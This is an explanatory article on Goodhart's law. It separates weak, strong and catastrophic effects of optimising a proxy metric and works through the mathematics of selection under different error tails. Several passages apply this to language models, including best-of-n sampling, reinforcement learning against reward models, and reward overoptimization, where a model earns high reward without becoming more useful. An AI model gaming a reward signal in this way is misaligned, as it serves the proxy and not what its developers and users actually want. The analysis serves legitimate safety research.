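# Weak and strong Goodhart effects: when pushing a metric further wastes effort and when it damages the goal

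## What does Goodhart's law say, and what does it leave open?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people turn it into a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to exam results, hospital targets, citation counts and the training of AI systems. In each case, somebody wants something that is hard to measure and pursues something easier to measure instead.

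The American psychologist Donald Campbell, in a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), described an employment office whose managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled. The staff began giving quick interviews that achieved little. The office's goal was to get people into suitable jobs, and up to a point the number of cases was presumably a sensible thing to track, since interviewers have to see people to place them. But suppose an interviewer goes from eight cases a day to sixteen. If just as many people find work as before, the office has wasted the extra effort. If fewer people find work, because nobody now gets the half hour they need, the extra effort has done damage.

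Campbell thought such standards were bad for the service, but he gave no placement figures that would show whether the push wasted effort or did damage. The standard wordings of Goodhart's law do not settle this either, for this office or any other.

### Three wordings

In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes how central banks began setting money supply targets in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control.

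Goodhart describes this as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry does give reasons why the law might hold. People whose behaviour the authorities want to control have a motive to adjust it to meet the target. The authorities, having announced a target, have a motive to overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. But this wording describes the collapse of a relationship between two sets of figures, after which inflation might be higher, lower or unchanged.

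Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart, having presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law has two parts, which he counted as separate laws. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...".

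Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, show how pressure on a metric can corrupt both the metric and the work it measures. Some departments under pressure to raise the rate made it unreliable by failing to record complaints, or by not recording them until they had solved the crime. Elsewhere, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of earlier burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed. This raised the clearance rate but made justice worse. Campbell admitted that the evidence for these effects was mostly anecdotal.

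The second half of Campbell's law comes closest to a claim about the goal, but "distort" could mean a small effect or a large one. A police department under pressure might keep worse records and still solve more crimes than before.

Most people know the law in a third form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it this way in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, adapting a phrase Keith Hoskin had used the year before. This wording describes only the measure, which can fail without the goal being harmed, just as a thermometer can break without the room getting colder. As Majka and El-Mhamdi point out in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the law had no mathematical statement until recent years, and attempts since then have produced rival definitions of its weak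 and strong forms.

Technical writers have sometimes kept this ambiguity. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the term to cases where people have used a metric so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". In the employment office example, the main question is which of the two it would be.

### Goal, metric and discrepancy

To pull the two outcomes apart one needs a name for the thing that people actually want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use science as an example. A university would like to hire good scientists and a funder would like to support good science, but nobody has a formula for either. So they fall back on impact, and since impact is also hard to measure, they count citations. Good science is the **goal**, G. The citation count is the **metric**, M.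 Whatever separates them is the **discrepancy**, which the paper writes with the Greek letter ξ (xi):

M = G + ξ

Suppose a paper's true value and its metric are on the same ten-point scale. One paper has a true value of 6 and gains 1 point from luck, so its metric is 7. Another has a true value of 3 but gains 5 points because it appeared in a fashionable field and its author cites it at every opportunity, so its metric is 8. A committee that goes by the metric will choose the second paper.

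The equation alone tells us nothing about how the metric relates to the goal, because some ξ makes it true for any goal and any metric on the same scale. It has consequences only when combined with assumptions about how large ξ gets, how often it gets that large, and whether it tends to be large for good papers or for bad ones.

### Two ways of applying pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody pushes the metric. The simplest way to push is to select. For example, a committee might keep only the candidates who score above a threshold on the metric. The smaller the fraction α (alpha) that it keeps, the greater the pressure, so keeping the top 1% applies much more pressure than keeping the top half.

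Another way is best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest metric. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes how the company does this with language models. The goal is an answer that people would find helpful or accurate, which takes careful human checking to determine. The metric is the score from a reward model, a second AI system trained to predict human preferences. The language model writes, say, 64 answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is roughly the same as keeping the top 1/n of the answers the model could have written.

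Both methods leave the pool of candidates as it was. Most AI training does something else. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an answer, receives a score, and undergoes a small adjustment that makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. After many rounds it may be writing answers that the original would almost never have written. There is no α to report here, so researchers measure how far the system has moved. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, the statisticians who introduced it). For each possible answer x, let P(x) be the original system's probability of giving it and Q(x) the new system's. Then

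KL = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

where Σ means adding up over all the answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. If the original gave a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, and the new system gives only answers of that kind but has otherwise not changed, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. The unit is the nat.

The same measure works for selection, so all three methods can be compared on one scale. Keeping the top fraction α is ln(1/α) nats, which is again 4.6 for the top 1%. Best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for n = 64. Because of the logarithm, the pressure from best-of-n grows slowly as n increases. In tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the goal began to fall. Reaching that with best-of-n would take around 60,000 answers per question. The comparison is rough, though, because best-of-n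 tends to improve the goal more per nat than reinforcement learning does, at least when the total is small.

AI systems are useful for studying Goodhart's law because experimenters can increase the pressure on a metric step by step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to measure progress toward the goal at each step.

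Unlike the members of a fixed pool, the interviewers and the police changed what they did. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore treat selection separately from cases where somebody intervenes, or where other people respond to the metric with aims of their own. The equation M = G + ξ still describes those cases, but people's actions can now increase ξ.

### Averages, correlation and tails

The result of selecting by a noisy metric depends partly on luck, so the relevant measure is the expected value of the goal, its average over many runs of the same procedure. This average can differ a lot from the typical result. Suppose a hiring rule finds someone worth 10 to the department nine times out of ten, and a fraud who does 90 worth of damage the other time. The expected value is zero, even though the rule nearly always seems to work.

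Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together in an exact straight line, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. When people call a metric good, they usually mean that it correlates highly with the goal. This can mislead because they have normally calculated the correlation across all candidates, and selection keeps only the top ones.

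Suppose that the quality of papers and the discrepancy are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Then half of the variation in citations comes from quality and half from the discrepancy.

| Papers kept, by citations | Average quality of those kept | Correlation of quality and citations among them |
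|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The right-hand column shows Goodhart's law more or less as Goodhart and Strathern worded it. A regularity weakens under pressure, and the measure gets worse at telling one top paper from another. The middle column still rises. Selecting on citations also selects for error, so the top papers are only about half as far above average as their citations suggest, but they are still better than the papers further down. Someone who watched only the correlation would conclude that the metric was failing, even though each tighter threshold still selected better papers.

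That result depends on the tails of the bell curve, the far ends where the extreme values lie. The bell curve, or normal distribution, has light tails, meaning that large values are rare and larger ones become rarer at an accelerating rate. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rarer much more slowly. Suppose two kinds of error each exceed 2 units about once in 44 cases. If the first kind is normal, with a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 4 units about once in 32,000 cases and 8 units about once in 1.6 quadrillion. If the second follows a power law in which every doubling in size makes an error eight times rarer, it exceeds 4 units about once in 350 cases and 8 units about once in 2,800. The two would be hard to tell apart in a sample of fifty. Personal wealth is heavy-tailed, so many people are more than ten times as rich as the average, while adult height is light-tailed and nobody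 is ten times as tall as the average.

### The curves that the goal can follow

A graph can plot the expected value of the goal against the selection pressure on the metric. With no pressure, the goal is at its starting level. As pressure increases, the metric rises because it is what the pressure selects for, but the goal may not rise with it.

It may rise steadily, as in the table. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a curve of this kind for a goal and a discrepancy that are both normally distributed.

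The goal may also level off. In another of their plots, the goal has a ceiling and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of error is rarer than the last by the same factor. The goal improves until the metric passes a certain threshold, then stays just short of the ceiling however high the metric goes. In the employment office, the interviewer would see sixteen people and place as many as before.

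The goal may instead rise and then fall. Their example keeps the ceiling but gives the discrepancy a power law, and the expected goal climbs, drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. A simpler case shows how this could happen. Take 10,000 papers with true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, averaging 5. The citation score is exactly right for all but ten of them, picked at random, which get an extra 100 points from a database fault. Keeping the top half by citations gives an average true value of 7.5. Keeping the top 300 gives 9.7, since the ten faulty entries hardly matter among so many good papers. In the top 20, the average is back to 7.5 because half of the papers are faulty entries. The top 10 are all faulty entries, so their average is 5, the same as picking papers at random.

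The fall stopped at 5 only because the fault affected good and bad papers alike. If it had affected only the ten worst papers, perhaps because their authors had tampered with the database, the strictest selection would have ended close to zero, far below where it began.

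## What exactly do "weak" and "strong" mean?

People who write about Goodhart's law disagree about which name belongs to which of these curves. Between 2022 and 2025, "strong" was given at least four meanings, and "catastrophic" was given two very different ones. Much of the confusion arises because some writers compare the goal with its starting level, others with its peak, and others with its worst possible value. One definition depends only on a correlation, not on the goal's level.

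### Worse than doing nothing

The phrase "the strong version of Goodhart's law" comes from Sohl-Dickstein's essay *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), which is mostly about machine learning. In the ordinary version, the goal eventually stops improving, while in the strong version it goes on to become much worse than "if you had done nothing at all", meaning much worse than its starting level. A shorter statement of the law in the same essay requires only that the goal "will grow worse" once somebody optimises the metric effectively. A goal that rose from 50 to 80 and then fell to 65 would satisfy only the shorter statement.

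Sohl-Dickstein's main example is overfitting. Someone who trains a program to label photographs has to test it on photographs it wasn't trained on. Accuracy on the training photographs is the metric, and accuracy on new photographs is the goal. Suppose a week of training raises the metric from 90% to 99% and the goal from 85% to 88%. The program has overfitted, because the gap has grown from 5 points to 11, but it also labels new photographs better than before. Sohl-Dickstein notes in a footnote that overfitting means the metric becomes better than the goal, and that this can happen without the goal getting worse in absolute terms.

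Another footnote applies the same reasoning to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-scoring option to have an inflated score. The curse explains why the gap between metric and goal widens as optimization pressure increases, but not why the goal itself would fall.

A small experiment in the essay shows the goal getting worse while the metric is perfect. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. A model with 4 adjustable numbers was too simple to pass through all ten, but it drew a smooth approximation. A model with 10 passed through every point, but it had to swing wildly everywhere else to do so, and it would predict new data extremely poorly. A model with 10,000 also passed through every point and stayed smooth in between. The last two models had the same perfect score on the metric, so nobody could have told from the score alone which one to trust.

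The essay extends the idea to examples including schools that teach to the test and cash bonuses for scientific papers. Sohl-Dickstein calls these examples "possibly facile" and gives no measurements for them. Teaching to the test might well leave children worse educated than a gentler testing regime would, but to meet the strong version as first described, it would have to leave them worse educated than no testing at all.

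### No better than the start

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, also measured from the starting level. They studied selection on a metric equal to the goal plus an independent error. If extreme values are much more common in the error than in the goal, the expected goal can rise at first and then fall back to its average among all candidates, which is no better than not selecting at all. They called this "catastrophic Goodhart". Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied the name to language models trained on a flawed reward, where it describes a model that earns an extremely high reward but is no more useful than the model it started from.

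One reader of the 2023 post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. An AI company might even take the result as reassurance that the worst case wastes effort but does no harm, and keep going.

The authors answered that they had borrowed the word "catastrophic" from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for when a system completely loses one skill while learning another. Such a system does the old task about as badly as chance, and not much worse. They also pointed out that with an independent error, the expected goal cannot drop below its starting value. The starting value may already be bad. A company whose safety training leaves its model no safer than before has a serious problem, even though nothing has deteriorated.

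The reply is reasonable, but "catastrophic" can still confuse readers because others use it for something much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an outcome catastrophic when the goal's expected value falls without limit, as does *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025).

### Definitions based on correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify a case by keeping the top fraction α of candidates by the metric and calculating the correlation between metric and goal within that group as α shrinks. They call the effect weak if the correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. They describe further optimisation as useless for the goal under a weak effect and harmful under a strong one, and the correlation is meant to distinguish the two.

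In the two examples where the goal has a ceiling, the correlation among top scorers matches the trend in the expected goal, at least for a while. With the exponential discrepancy, the correlation becomes exactly zero once the expected goal has levelled off, at about 0.986 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the power law, the correlation turns negative as the expected goal drops from near 1 towards its starting level of 0.5.

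But in the power-law example, the correlation then rises back towards zero because the goal has almost no further to fall. Someone who looked only at the very top scorers would find a correlation near zero and might call the effect weak, even though nearly all the gains had been lost.

Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the correlation as only a first check and bring in the expected goal as well. They distinguish four outcomes under extreme pressure:

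- With no Goodhart effect, the correlation among top scorers stays positive and the expected goal goes to its maximum.
- In the benign outcome, the correlation falls to zero but the expected goal still goes to its maximum.
- In the weak outcome, the expected goal stays below some level that is short of its maximum.
- In the strong outcome, the expected goal goes to its minimum.

This is an improvement because a goal that keeps rising now has its own name, but the categories overlap. A goal that falls to its minimum also stays below some level short of its maximum, so every strong case meets the formal condition for weak. The first two categories also overlap. When the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normal, the correlation among top scorers is positive at every threshold but tends to zero, which satisfies both conditions.

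Majka and El-Mhamdi also define "strong" in two ways. In the body of the paper, they say that the strong case is when the expected goal decreases as somebody optimises the metric, and that this is what the 2024 paper meant. Their formal condition is much stricter, because it requires the goal to fall to its minimum.

The difference matters for one of the most important cases, a light-tailed goal with an independent, heavy-tailed discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their power-law example of this case strong. The summary of results in the 2025 paper, which shares an author, lists the same combination as weak. Both labels follow from the formal definitions, because the goal falls far enough from its peak to make the correlation negative, but the goal stops falling at 0.5, well above its minimum of 0.

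The phrase "the goal goes to zero" can mislead because zero means different things in different papers. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, the goal averages 1 across all candidates and cannot go below 0, so zero is the worst possible result. When Kwa and colleagues use the phrase, zero is the starting level.

### Why a falling correlation does not make a metric useless

Correlation can also be a poor guide to whether more pressure is worthwhile. In the previous section's citation table, the average quality of papers rose while the correlation fell. A better metric shows the problem more clearly, and the figures are easy to derive.

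Let the goal and the discrepancy be independent and normal, with an overall correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal. Measure the goal in standard deviations from its average, and let Z be the metric rescaled in the same way. Then

G = 0.9 Z + e

where e is the part of the goal that the metric cannot predict. It averages zero whatever the value of Z, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

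Selecting on the metric has no effect on e, which still averages zero among the candidates who remain. The expected goal is therefore 0.9 times the average of Z in that group. For the top fraction α of a normal distribution, the average is

λ = φ(z) / α

where z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and λ is 1.75, which gives an expected goal of 1.58.

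The correlation depends on how much Z still varies within the group. Its variance there is

k = 1 + zλ − λ²

The metric's variance is 0.169 among the top 10%, compared with 1 among all candidates. The metric therefore contributes 0.81 × 0.169 = 0.137 to the goal's variance, while e still contributes 0.19. The squared correlation is 0.137 / (0.137 + 0.19), or 0.42, so the correlation is 0.65. The same steps give the other rows.

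| Candidates kept | Expected goal, selecting on the metric | Expected goal, selecting on the goal itself | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top 10% | 1.58 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.40 | 2.67 | 0.54 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.03 | 3.37 | 0.47 |

At every level of selection, the metric delivers 90% of what a perfect measure would, so it remains just as useful for selection. The correlation falls only because the remaining candidates have similar scores, so a larger share of the differences between them comes from things the metric never captured.

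Pushing harder would eventually bring the correlation arbitrarily close to zero, but only slowly. Getting it down to 0.1 would mean keeping about one candidate in 10⁹², and the expected value of the goal would then be about 18 standard deviations above average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang recognise how slow this is and call it a "very weak" Goodhart's law.

Maier and colleagues are less careful, describing the weak regime as one where the correlation falls to zero from above and optimisation "becomes useless". In the normal example, the correlation does fall this way but optimisation remains useful, so a correlation that shrinks towards zero is no evidence that further optimisation is pointless. Their paper argues for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI, and this argument may still hold because most of it rests on the strong regime.

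### Restriction of range

Psychologists who study exams call this effect restriction of range. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, gives the example of studying how age affects athletic performance using only students of typical college age. Age would seem to matter very little, although toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy twenty-year-olds.

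Small was responding to a dispute over the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school. A study of astronomers who had won competitive fellowships found that their scores on the physics exam varied widely, and concluded that the exam was no use for predicting success. The American Astronomical Society then urged astronomy programmes to drop the GRE or give it less weight. But fellowship winners have already passed several rounds of selection, and those with low scores probably got through on other strengths.

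To show the effect of selection alone, Small simulated thousands of applicants with a test score and a second trait, such as research experience. The score and the trait each accounted for a quarter of the variation in later performance, and the rest was chance. The simulated departments admitted the top 23% of applicants. Among those admitted, the test score could have a very low correlation with performance, even though the simulation was built so that the score predicted performance. The correlation could even be negative if the departments had weighted the two traits badly.

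According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt described judging a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it has selected as a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago. Researchers can often correct for this mistake. In the simplest case, which *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* calls direct range restriction, an institution selects from the top down on the test score alone. Researchers can then reverse the calculation above to get from a correlation of 0.65 among the top 10% to 0.9 among all applicants.

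When people select on the metric alone, the sign of the correlation is more informative than its size. A positive correlation within the group means that some stricter cut-off would raise the goal's expected value, and a negative one means that some stricter cut-off would lower it. Small's negative correlations don't have this meaning, because the departments were also selecting on a second trait.

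### Best bets and best candidates

The top scorer is seldom the best candidate, even when the metric works well, which is a separate source of confusion. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains this with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 above. The ten are richer on average, but the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, compared with only about 1.5 for the most conscientious of the ten. The richest person therefore probably belongs to the larger group.

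Someone who had to bet on one person, knowing only their intelligence, should still choose from the ten. Lewis makes the same point about basketball, where the tallest players are not the best, but a person who is 6'11" is a better bet than one who is 6'4". Thomas and Kwa call this a sort of "weak Goodhart" effect. In this additional sense of "weak", more of the metric still means more of the goal on average.

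### Terms for the outcomes

Clearer terms would depend only on how the expected goal changes as pressure rises. In the **benign case**, the metric becomes less informative among top scorers, but the expected goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In a **weak effect**, more pressure raises the metric while the expected goal stays flat, short of its maximum. In a **strong effect**, more pressure raises the metric while the expected goal falls.

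The strong effect has two forms. In a **loss of gains**, the goal falls from its peak back towards the starting level. In **net harm**, it falls below the starting level. If a goal starts at 50, peaks at 80 and then drops to 65, pushing less hard would have been better, but the result is still better than if the metric had been ignored. If it drops to 40, ignoring the metric would have been better. With a weak effect, the goal stays at 80 and only the extra effort is wasted, although that could be a lot of effort in a busy employment office.

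The older labels match these terms only in places:

| Outcome | Example | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues | Sohl-Dickstein, longer statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign case | Independent normal goal and discrepancy | Very weak | Benign | Not catastrophic | Not strong |
| Weak effect | Goal with a ceiling, independent exponential discrepancy | Weak | Weak | Not catastrophic | Not strong |
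| Strong effect, loss of gains | Goal with a ceiling, independent power-law discrepancy | Strong | Weak | Catastrophic | Not strong |
| Strong effect, net harm | Discrepancy with its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest | Infinite | Strong | Catastrophic | Strong |

The terms describe what happens over some range of pressure, and a metric can pass from one to another as pressure increases, as in the power-law example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a case where the goal has a ceiling and the discrepancy is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Their computations suggest that the expected goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level than before, but they have not proved this and warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. If they are right, someone who tested only the middle of the range would find a strong effect and miss the later recovery.

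## Why do rare large errors decide whether extra pressure is wasted or costly?

The benign case, the weak effect and the loss of gains can all arise when the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Independence means that the errors for good and bad candidates come from the same distribution, so a bad paper is as likely as a good one to gain five points by luck. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

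Real errors often depend on the goal, which can make the outcome much worse. But the case where errors are independent of the goal can be solved exactly, and it shows how much can go wrong when a metric is merely noisy and nobody is gaming it.

### How a cut-off weights the candidates

Suppose a committee keeps every candidate whose metric is at least m. A candidate whose goal value is g gets through only if the discrepancy supplies the rest, so ξ has to be at least m − g. Among the candidates who get through, the number with goal value g is therefore proportional to

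(how common g was to begin with) × P(ξ ≥ m − g)

where P stands for probability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive their results on independent errors from this weighting. If p(g) is the original density of the goal, the expected goal after selection is

E[G | M ≥ m] = ∫ g p(g) P(ξ ≥ m − g) dg / ∫ p(g) P(ξ ≥ m − g) dg

Raising the cut-off m doesn't change p(g), so it can change the mix of candidates only through P(ξ ≥ m − g). A better candidate needs less luck to pass, so this probability is at least as large for them. How much larger it is depends on the distribution of ξ.

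Suppose the cut-off is 2 and two candidates have goal values of 1.0 and 0.9. The better one needs an error of at least 1.0 to reach it, and the other needs at least 1.1. If the larger error is far rarer, the better candidate is much more likely to reach the cut-off. If it is almost as common, the two have almost the same chance, and a high score is little help in telling which of them is better.

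The table compares these two candidates under three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The exponential error has a rate of 10, so P(ξ ≥ x) = e^(−10x), and its standard deviation is also 0.1. The power-law error is always at least 0.1, and above that P(ξ ≥ x) = (0.1/x)³, so doubling x divides this probability by eight. Its standard deviation is 0.087. The three errors have different averages, but this doesn't affect selection because the average shifts every score by the same amount.

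| Cut-off | Advantage of the better candidate, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 times likelier to pass | 2.7 times | 8 times |
| 1.5 | 290 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 2.0 | 40,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

With normally distributed errors, good candidates' advantage grows as the cut-off gets stricter. With exponential errors it stays the same, and with power-law errors it shrinks towards zero.

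### One goal and three kinds of error

Suppose the goal G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its expected value starts at 0.5.

Exponential errors are the easiest to work out. Once the cut-off reaches 1, every candidate needs a positive error to pass, and the weight on goal value g is

e^(−10(m − g)) = e^(−10m) × e^(10g)

The cut-off appears only in e^(−10m), which is the same for every candidate and cancels. What remains is e^(10g), which strongly favours good candidates but does not depend on m at all. The expected goal is

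∫ g e^(10g) dg / ∫ e^(10g) dg = 1/(1 − e^(−10)) − 1/10 ≈ 0.90

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. About 10% of candidates score 1 or more. The expected goal therefore reaches 0.90 when the committee keeps the top 10%, and it is still 0.90 if the committee keeps one candidate in a million. This is a weak effect.

The metric and the goal have zero correlation in this region because exponential errors are memoryless. If an error exceeds some level, it does so by the same amount on average, whatever the level. People who clear the cut-off therefore clear it by 0.1 on average, however large an error they needed to reach it.

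With the power-law error, the weight is proportional to 1/(m − g)³ once the cut-off reaches 1.1. The integrals then simplify to

E[G | M ≥ m] = m / (2m − 1)

The expected goal peaks at about 0.924, when the committee keeps roughly the top 8% of candidates. It falls to 0.917 at a cut-off of 1.1, which keeps the top 5%, then to 0.667 at a cut-off of 2, which keeps one in 2,700, and to 0.556 at a cut-off of 5, which keeps one in 89,000. As the cut-off rises further, the expected goal approaches 0.5. The whole gain from 0.5 to 0.924 eventually disappears, so this is a strong effect in the form of a loss of gains.

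With a cut-off of 5, the best possible candidate needs an error of at least 4 to pass, and the worst needs an error of at least 5. Errors of at least 4 are only about twice as common as errors of at least 5, so the best candidate is only about twice as likely to pass as the worst. With a cut-off of 101, the best candidate is only 3% more likely to pass, so the committee's selection is little better than choosing at random.

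With power-law errors, the candidates who pass with higher scores also tend to do worse on the goal. For this particular tail, errors of at least x average 1.5x, so candidates who needed a larger error to pass tend to overshoot the cut-off by more. A candidate who needed an error of 1 clears it by 0.5 on average, while one who needed 0.2 clears it by 0.1. Within the top 5%, the correlation between metric and goal is about −0.30.

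Normal errors give no such simple formula, but the better candidate's advantage grows without limit, so the expected goal slowly approaches 1. All three cases are shown below at the same levels of selection.

| Candidates kept | Expected goal, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Top 50% | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.745 |
| Top 10% | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.921 |
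| Top 1% | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.847 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.965 | 0.900 | 0.717 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.612 |
| Top 0.0001% | 0.978 | 0.900 | 0.525 |

Anyone who compared the three metrics by keeping the top 10% would choose the one with power-law errors, even though it is the worst of the three when keeping the top 1% or less.

The fall in true value lasts only if the large errors vary in size. In the earlier example, the ten papers whose scores were inflated by the database fault were no better than average as a group. But the fault gave each of them the same bonus, so their scores still put them in the right order. A committee that kept only the highest-scoring paper would therefore get the best of those ten, with an average true value of about 9.1 out of 10.

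Every real-world error has some upper limit, and the goal may recover in the same way close to that limit. This recovery matters only if selection is strong enough to reach the limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a quantity with a finite range cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but they treat an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

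### Correlation affects when the fall begins

The overall correlation between metric and goal gives no warning of any of this. When goal and discrepancy are independent, the correlation is

ρ = √( Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) )

where Var is the variance. A goal that is uniform between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The correlation is therefore 0.945 for the normal and exponential errors and 0.958 for the power-law error. The metric that eventually loses all its gains has the highest correlation of the three.

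A more accurate metric with the same kind of errors would only postpone the problem. Suppose the committee makes every power-law error ten times smaller, which raises the correlation from 0.958 to 0.9996. For any cut-off m above 1.01, the expected goal is still m/(2m − 1), or 0.667 at a cut-off of 2, because the size of the errors cancels out of the weights. But far fewer candidates now score above 2, so the committee would have to keep one in 2.7 million, instead of one in 2,700, to do this badly. That improvement may be enough if the committee never looks at more than a few thousand candidates.

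Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whether or Where?* that the tail of the error determines whether the goal can fall, and the correlation determines where the fall appears. They tested this by simulating best-of-n selection with a uniform goal, several kinds of error, six levels of correlation and values of n up to 512, with 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination.

The goal rose at every level of correlation when errors were normal, and it never fell when errors had exponential tails. The heavy-tailed errors came from Student's t distributions, whose tails follow a power law in which the power is a parameter called the degrees of freedom. With 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the goal rose and then clearly fell at all six levels of correlation. A higher correlation made the fall later and smaller but did not prevent it.

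With 30 degrees of freedom, the goal was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to its starting level. The return happens at a rate of n^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom, which is extremely slow when ν is large. At n = 512, this factor has dropped to 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom but only to 0.81 for 30. A tail can be heavy by the mathematical definition and still do no damage at any practical level of selection.

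### How far the example generalises

Nothing in the argument depends on the goal being uniform. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for any goal with an upper limit. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's probability density falls as the error grows, measured far out in the tail. They show that the expected goal among extreme scorers approaches

E[G e^(λG)] / E[e^(λG)]

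For the exponential error above, λ is 10 and the formula gives 0.90. For normal errors, the rate grows without limit and the expected goal approaches its maximum. For power-law errors, the rate falls to zero, so every weight equals 1 and the formula gives E[G], the starting level. The rate also falls to zero for log-normal errors, so any late recovery in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's log-normal simulation could only be temporary.

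This result describes only the limit, and the expected goal could in principle fall on the way there. Gui and colleagues show that more selection never lowers the expected goal, whatever the goal's distribution, if the log-density of the errors is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Normal errors meet this condition, as do Laplace errors, which follow a two-sided version of the exponential distribution.

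They also show that, for normal errors, the expected goal at a given score rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of the goal among candidates with that score, divided by the variance of the error. Progress therefore slows as the top candidates become more alike in the goal. In the table, the gain from 0.972 to 0.978 took a hundred times as much selection because there was hardly any room left to improve.

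El-Mhamdi and Hoang had worked out several of these cases separately. Their Theorem 1 covers a uniform goal with exponential errors, and Theorem 3 covers a uniform goal with power-law errors. Theorem 4 gives a closer analysis of the power-law case at the cut-off where even the best candidates need at least the minimum error to pass, which is 1.1 in the example here. When errors are small and roughly follow this power law, the correlation among those who pass can fall to −0.5. Theorem 2 covers the benign case, in which the goal and the errors are both normally distributed.

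The paper's constants are worth checking before reusing its numbers. The text takes the variance of a uniform goal to be 1 when it is 1/12, and it appears to multiply by √12 where it should divide when converting noise level to error size. The errors behind the plots are therefore 12 times as large as the stated noise level of 1/256 implies. With the correct size, the plateau in the exponential case would be at 0.999 instead of 0.986. The curves would keep their shapes, and the formulas written in terms of the exponential rate are correct.

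### Goals without an upper limit

A goal with no maximum needs separate treatment because a very high score might come from an extremely good candidate. Kwa and colleagues prove one theorem for this case with light-tailed errors and another with heavy-tailed errors.

They prove in Theorem 6 that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the expected goal rises without limit as the cut-off rises. For any level c, candidates whose goal value is above c + 1 need at least one unit less error to pass than candidates below c. In such a light tail, an error one unit larger is rarer by a factor that grows without limit as the cut-off rises, so the share of passing candidates who are below c shrinks to zero. This is true for every c, so the expected goal eventually passes every level. They assume nothing about the goal's own tail.

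Exponential errors fall just outside the theorem, because they become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit of size. Suppose the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error is exponential with a rate of 2. By the weighting formula, the expected goal levels off at 2 standard deviations above average, so the effect is weak even though much better candidates exist.

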